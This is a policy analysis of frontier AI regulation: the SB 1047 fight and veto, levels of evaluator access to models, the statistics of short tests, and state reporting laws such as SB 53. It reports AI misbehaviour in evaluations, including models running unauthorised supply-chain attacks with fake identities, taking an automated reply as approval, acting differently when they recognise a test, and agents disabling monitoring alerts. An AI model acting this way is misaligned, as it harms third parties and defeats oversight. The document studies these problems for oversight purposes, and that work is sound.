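In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have let California act against a frontier developer before anyone was hurt. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models above the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure. If it could, it would certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise it would have to secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and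 delay training while an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the documents and issue guidance.

The state attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing. A court could have fined a developer for breaking the rules even if nobody had been harmed. It could also have ordered the developer to do or stop doing something (an injunction) or to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A separate clause allowed the court to order the model shut down and did not repeat that condition.

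Anthropic (2024) objected to early enforcement in a letter of 23 July, after the bill had changed several times. The company agreed that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but said that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might well enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it cited its own safety policy, which was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the company still uncovered many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch.

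Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety protocol but letting them decide its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The company also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. The state could still have acted before harm occurred if a developer had not written, published or followed a protocol, if it had made false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent.

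Anthropic's proposal is close to Shavell's case for liability where companies know more than officials, and it is open to his objection that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Liability would begin with mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any developer owns. Anthropic suggested that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. Anthropic partly conceded this point by including an exception for imminent catastrophic risk. The exception would have helped only if officials had learned of the danger in time, and Anthropic also wanted to remove the requirement that developers file their protocols with the state.

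Supporters replied that the bill was already mild. In an August letter, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig noted that no developer would need a licence or the state's permission to train or release a model, and that companies would assess their own risks. Wiener said that the bill required large developers to carry out tests they had already promised. His argument is a good answer to complaints about cost but a weaker one to Anthropic, which worried less about having to test than about officials deciding whether the tests and safeguards were good enough.

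On that question Wiener mostly compromised. In a statement from his office, quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, he said he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" amendments from Anthropic, though not all it had requested. According to the bill campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave parts of its role to a board and an existing state agency.

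The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with some expensive modified versions. The table compares what the attorney general could have asked a court to do to a developer under the bill's first and last versions.

| Remedy | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
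|---|---|---|
| Main fine | Available without harm; up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat | Only after harm or for an imminent threat; up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat |
| Injunction | Only after harm or for an imminent threat | Available without either |
| Deletion of the model | Only after harm or for an imminent threat | Not mentioned; the court could grant any relief it thought appropriate |

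The amendments had weakened one early power and strengthened another. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million, a small sum for a company that could afford to train such a model. The injunction mattered far more. The final bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to block the release of a model that the developer's own tests had shown to be dangerous.

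The state would have had to make that case in court, and the bill gave it no power to test the model itself. The state could demand the full safety protocol and the reports from the annual private audits required from 2026. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including some near misses, such as a failure of important controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. But a developer could submit its first assessment of a model's dangers up to 30 days after it began using the model beyond training and evaluation. If it released the model to the public within that time, the assessment could arrive after the release.

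In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the bill's provision for injunctions a possible route to overreach, but judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It added that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two to three years, once good practice was better established. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), in a letter to the speaker of the state assembly, acknowledged the improvements but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

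### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

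His first objection was fair. The state could adjust the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million cost floor would rise only with inflation, so the bill would not cover a cheap model built from scratch, however dangerous it was. The floor was meant to spare small companies, and no cost threshold can do that and also cover every dangerous model. His second objection was less convincing for the harms the bill covered. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in an ordinary chat window, whether or not a hospital or power company also uses it.

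Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for "proactive guardrails" with clear, enforceable consequences. But the empirical evidence he wanted was scarce in 2024, and the bill would have produced some of it by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety.

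Newsom convened experts to advise on what should follow SB 1047. Their work led to SB 53, a 2025 law that imposed disclosure duties instead. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it avoided the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

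## 2024 to 2026: what evaluators found they need access to

The agreement at Bletchley Park left open how much access government testers would get. Access can range from typing questions into a chatbot to reading the developer's training records. A test with shallow access may find a danger, but failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the terms that later work on evaluator access uses. An evaluator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They also introduced the term outside-the-box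 access for information about how the developer built and tested the model. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside testers of the leading proprietary models had little more than black-box access.

Because a model's possible inputs are practically unlimited, testing can reveal dangerous answers but can't prove that the model is safe unless the evaluator assumes something about the untested inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because it works on any kind of model, tests the system itself instead of a description of it, and carries less risk than deeper access.

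### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with only the public interface can find out whether an ordinary user could get something dangerous from the product. If the product refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked it. Public access also usually begins at release, which is too late for a regulator who wants to act before then.

A developer can help by switching off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or by supplying a version of the model that it never trained to refuse. The evaluator can then measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that AISI, the British institute, disables classifiers in its hacking tests for this reason. The result does not show how dangerous the released product is, so the evaluator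 also has to test the safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, declined to do it or deliberately underperformed. It can also expose cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

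Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the evaluator chooses, can reveal a dangerous ability that the developer's safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. This matters most when users will also be able to fine-tune the model, as they can with open weights. Failing to find a dangerous ability this way is weaker evidence than finding one, because the evaluator may have trained the model badly.

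Weights and activations may show information that a model holds but that doesn't appear in its answers. An evaluator who can only query a chatbot can collect answers that flatter users' political views, but finding none proves little. With access to activations, the evaluator can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to those politics. White-box access also lets a program calculate which small changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, which is much faster than guessing. These methods are imperfect, and nobody can yet fully explain how a large model works.

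Evaluators can use training records, incident logs and staff interviews to learn what the developer knew, how it reacted to bad results, and which tests it has already run, so that they can run different ones. These sources cannot show how the model will behave in a new situation, and they are only as complete as the company's record-keeping. Companies often share much less. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR would have needed those results to check the claim.

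### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) revised this scheme by separating access to the model from information about it and adding the time allowed for testing. More of one can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities needs fewer runs to get a precise result. But a complete description of the training data does not make it easy to find a hidden trigger by asking the model questions, and documents are of little use without time to read them.

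One paper proposed three levels of access and matched them to the standard of "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses but does not define.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; written reasoning; versions with fewer safeguards | Broad topics in the training data; details of safeguards; the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
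| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Also how the developer ran its tests and configured the model | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Also activations, unrestricted methods of fine-tuning and the classifiers themselves | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | A release that depends on the result |

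Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. Using only public information about what companies provide, they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. Open-weight models provide most of the evidence that such methods find more. This is awkward for a regulator with the power to restrict a model, because Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for that kind of decision.

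### The Astra test

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off, for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. The task did not authorise any such attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's conduct included deceiving simulated software developers with fake identities. It still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly.

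By contrast, OpenAI's system card, drawing on the company's own tests, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement gave results from a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The announcement left out the independent findings about supply-chain attacks, although the system card included them.

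Both sets of results can be correct, because the companies and institutes that test a model put it in different situations. A score of 0% in one situation is weak evidence about another. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deeper access, because AISI used different tasks as well as a model without classifiers. But OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so an evaluator with access only to the released model might never have seen it. For the same reason, 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the released model would attack anyone.

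The model's written reasoning also helped explain its behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the messages and actions might have blamed a careless supervisor and missed that Astra had continued despite evidence that nobody had considered its request.

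### Models that recognise a test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently when it found signs that it was in a simulation. A model that acts well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model might also look more dangerous than it is if it attacks a simulated target because nothing real is at stake.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the share of samples in which the models wrote that they might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5%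 for o4-mini. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain part of the drop in covert actions, which makes it hard to tell how much the models' behaviour improved.

The two organisations also examined a separate training run that aimed only to make a model more capable and included no training against deception. During that run, the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, so safety training is not the only cause. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head pointed out that such reasoning had also increased outside OpenAI, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

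*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of their behaviour. Repeating a test would not remove this error, because the model could recognise the test every time.

The percentages also cover only what models write down. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may recognise them less often, or it may recognise them without writing it down. This is probably the best argument for white-box access before a release. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators may be able to detect deliberate underperformance from a model's activations, which would help if its written reasoning became less informative.

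### How much a short test can establish

Even if a model never recognises a test, chance limits what a small number of runs can show. Suppose it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 100 clean runs, set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

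An evaluator who sees no failures in 100 test runs can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs without a failure, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. A model that fails in 0.1% of tasks would still fail about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

Results from very small samples are even less precise. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% range for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the top. An official who reads "30%" in a report may therefore not know whether the model seldom succeeds or usually does.

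If Sol's true rate of completed attacks was 6.3%, the figure AISI reported, an evaluator with only ten runs would have seen no attack slightly more than half the time. At AISI's figure of 29.2% for Astra, the chance of seeing no attack in ten runs would have been about 3%.

Showing that a danger is common takes far fewer runs than ruling out a rare one. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built as its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Those 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate under those conditions is above about 78%. A short period of access may therefore be enough to justify a delay, but much too short to provide reassurance.

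### What this means for time limits

Evaluators have often had little time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy. At that pace, an evaluator working with one copy of the model could finish about three runs in a 168-hour week. If all three failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%.

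Running many copies at once solves much of this problem. At the median cost of $429 per success, 100 runs would cost about $43,000, and with 100 copies half of them might finish within two days. A rule on access therefore needs to cover how many days an evaluator gets, how many copies it may run, and how much computing each copy may use. The computing limit matters because AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes the measured ability. To help evaluators get more from a fixed budget, AISI has published a tool that stops a test once its result is precise enough and keeps running where the uncertainty is greatest.

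Extra copies don't save time on work that people have to do. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Even 20 working days may be enough only for an evaluator that already has its tests ready, which favours a permanent institute over a team assembled after a warning.

Testing safeguards also takes longer as they improve. In December 2025 the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time AISI needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Every system AISI tested still had some weakness, but an evaluator who stopped after an hour could have wrongly concluded that the newer safeguards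 had none.

In 2025, CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute used early access to learn how the system worked and later tested the released version. CAISI first thought that attackers could not use the flaws. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another weakness, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time.

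Findings about Astra's hacking ability changed over three months as well. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security company Irregular, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every run it completed. The tests differed, so the results are not directly comparable. AISI's network had no human defenders, some protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI had expected every model released in 2026 to fail the test, and it described the results as a minimum estimate of what the models could do.

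Longer access can delay a useful product and take up the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during the 20 days and release a version the evaluator hasn't tested. A short retest of the final version would reduce that problem, but it would have the same statistical limits as any other short test.

### Theft, trade secrets and careless evaluators

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is that it creates more ways to steal a model. Stolen weights, like published ones, are beyond a regulator's control. Even partial access can reveal trade secrets, as when researchers worked out details of a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returned. An evaluator's notes may also be dangerous if they describe how to get past a safeguard. Someone who tests models for several companies could carry one company's methods to another.

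Casper and colleagues argue that an evaluator can use white-box methods without having a copy of the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the evaluator's programs there. The evaluator could first develop those programs on a mock version of the model. This isn't completely secure, because some internal measurements would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the weights. They therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

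For the most sensitive work, evaluators could visit a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities. Evaluators could also be bound by legal duties of confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest, as financial auditors are. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting evaluators, giving them accounts that expire automatically, and logging everything they open. Developers already trust many employees with trade secrets, and Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than evaluators because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

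These replies are convincing for trade secrets, which other industries have long experience handling. They are less convincing for model weights, because a single theft could do permanent damage and some of the proposed technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Developers need staff to set up and supervise access, and those staff may be busy preparing the release. Standard procedures and a single contact person would help. Charnock and colleagues also note that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits might exceed the costs. This is weak evidence that the same holds for white-box access, since companies have mostly volunteered for much shallower access.

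Evaluators can also cause harm while testing a model. In summer 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

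AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. It did this partly so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had not told them explicitly what they could use the access for. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted their network access, and thought that with the classifiers also off, the attacks were entirely predictable. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

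The conditions that make a test of dangerous abilities informative also make it hazardous, so a law that gives officials access to a model should require them to contain it strictly. Testing on the developer's premises would not be enough by itself, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

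## 2025 to 2026: state laws that make developers report the risks they see

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois adopted laws that require frontier developers to report some of what they learn about their models. Testing a frontier model well takes weeks, deep access and strict containment. Reports require less of a government because the developer has already done the work. How early a state can act on them depends on what the developer must report and when.

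### What a regulator needs to know, and when

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes what developers should report and who should receive it. Details of current and upcoming training runs would go only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. Test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. For hacking, developers would report any new software flaws a model has discovered and any evidence that it can copy itself. For biology, they would report how much more a model helps than existing methods that don't use AI.

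They also wanted reports of near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use.

Kolt and colleagues left open what should trigger a report. The trigger could be a date, such as a fixed number of days before release, or the moment a model reaches some level of ability. For Astra, a rule triggered by possible Critical hacking ability would have led to a report on about 6 August 2026, while one triggered by release could have led to a report as late as 3 September.

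Even the earlier date would have left little time for outside testing. The EU code's 20 working days, counted from Monday 10 August, would have ended on 4 September, the day after the release. Building a new test can take months, as it did for AISI's hardest one. So a regulator that wants suitable tests ready needs to hear about a model while the developer is still planning or training it.

The table lists the main kinds of information, the decisions they support and what the law provides. Most entries concern SB 53, California's 2025 law, which was the only one of the three state laws in force in 2026.

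| Information | Decision it supports | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Whether to test the model independently, warn likely targets or seek a delay | SB 53: a summary by the day of release; New York: the same from 2027 |
| Forecasts of what the next model will be able to do | Which tests to build and which experts to hire | SB 53: nothing |
| Planned training runs | When testers must be ready; whether to check containment first | SB 53: nothing; President Biden's 2023 order required this until President Trump revoked it |
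| Internal deployment | Whether to seek limits on what the model can reach inside the company | SB 53: a confidential summary of the developer's risk assessments, normally every three months |
| State of safeguards | Whether release is acceptable, and on what conditions | SB 53: a description of the developer's approach, and a summary at release |
| Security of the weights | Whether thieves could take the model before its release | SB 53: a description of security practices; a theft normally counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury |
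| Near misses | Whether to warn other developers or look more closely at one | SB 53: only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |

### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 follows an approach that Governor Newsom's expert group called "trust but verify" in its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

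Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53 as more flexible than SB 1047 because it lets companies fill in the requirements as they work out what good practice is.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

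Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by size and cost, but the law he signed uses the same computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from its own use of a model. The framework covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. To count as catastrophic, the risk must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack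 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The state sets no danger threshold of its own. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser threshold and publish the change afterwards.

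SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Because it can publish the report on the day of release, officials may not learn of a dangerous result until the public can already use the model. The developer can also remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years, but the law gives no official a right to read it.

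The most useful provision for early action requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. Developers also only have to summarize assessments they have done. Each developer must explain in its framework how it assesses internal risks, and must follow that framework, but it decides how much assessment to commit to.

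### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for companies' lawyers, notes that the law does not define "discover", even though the reporting period starts at discovery.

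Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

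Under SB 53, only deception can qualify as an incident without any harm, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A test result that reveals a new hacking ability is not an incident, so the law would not have required OpenAI to file an incident report about its August finding on Astra.

Even the clause on deception leaves much to the developer's judgement. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That looks close to what the clause describes, but to decide whether it had to report, a developer in that position would need to judge whether the agents had used deception and whether the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

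The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to warn other developers. Aviation had the same gap before the 1974 crash near Dulles. Kolt and colleagues proposed closing it by giving developers that share their safety information access to what others share. Governments would know which company had sent a report, but other developers could receive a version without the name.

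### Whistleblowers, penalties and the missing powers

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. If an employee shows that such a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

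This protection may be the law's best source of early warning, because an employee can speak up before any release, quarterly summary or injury. But it covers few people. A programmer without safety duties who comes across the same evidence must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident, failing to follow the company's own framework and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they are not named in the penalty clause.

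SB 53 does not allow any official to require access to a model, or to delay, restrict or stop one. Kolt and colleagues wanted the government body that receives reports to have the legal authority to respond, along with technical skill, good security and independence. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no such authority. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law creates no dedicated regulator, grants no binding regulatory authority and does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

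Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* counts it as a strength that the law does not require approval before release, because this leaves companies room to experiment. This is a reasonable argument against setting fixed technical standards in 2025, when evaluators were still learning which tests worked. It is a weaker defence of the late reporting dates, because a duty to send officials a dangerous test result within days of finding it would not tell a company how to build or test its models.

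### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill would place broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act requires the same frameworks and release reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

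New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and gives the department broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department may therefore be able to demand more detailed reports without a new statute. Large developers must pay for the oversight, much as drug companies help fund the FDA's reviews. But the final act omits independent audits and whistleblower protection, two checks on developers' honesty that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

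Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028. Tech Jacks Solutions, describing the bill before Pritzker signed it, said developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of physical harm.

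| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Normal deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the bill before signature |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

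Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since frontier developers will operate in all of them. If so, the strictest version of each duty could matter most, because a company that must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting the 15 days California allows.

### Who audits the auditors?

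The main criticism of these laws is that developers choose what to assess, and therefore what they must report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues on similar grounds that transparency alone is not enough. Defenders can reply that audits and penalties for false statements will keep developers honest.

Audits can correct part of the problem. If a company promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons before every release, and then skips the test, an auditor with access to its records should notice. But the auditor has nothing to object to if the company never promised the test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. This could encourage companies to make vague promises, which are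 harder to break.

An annual audit may also come too late for early action. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December AISI had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who visits once a year will often examine the records of a model the developer has already replaced.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected on practical grounds that the Illinois audits had no standard method, no qualified profession and no agreed rules of evidence, Tech Jacks Solutions reported. These gaps are a good reason for the delay until 2028, and California has started to fill them. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for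 their independence.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the SB 813 framework as voluntary. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for the assessments and stricter, optional ones. These would have addressed the main criticism more directly, because auditors could have assessed a company against standards it had not written itself.

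Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a client. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. The Boeing employees who certified their own company's aircraft for the FAA faced stronger pressure of this kind. Kolt and colleagues suggested that regulators approve the auditors. A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and paying for it from fees like New York's, so that the auditor would not lose its next contract by writing a critical report.

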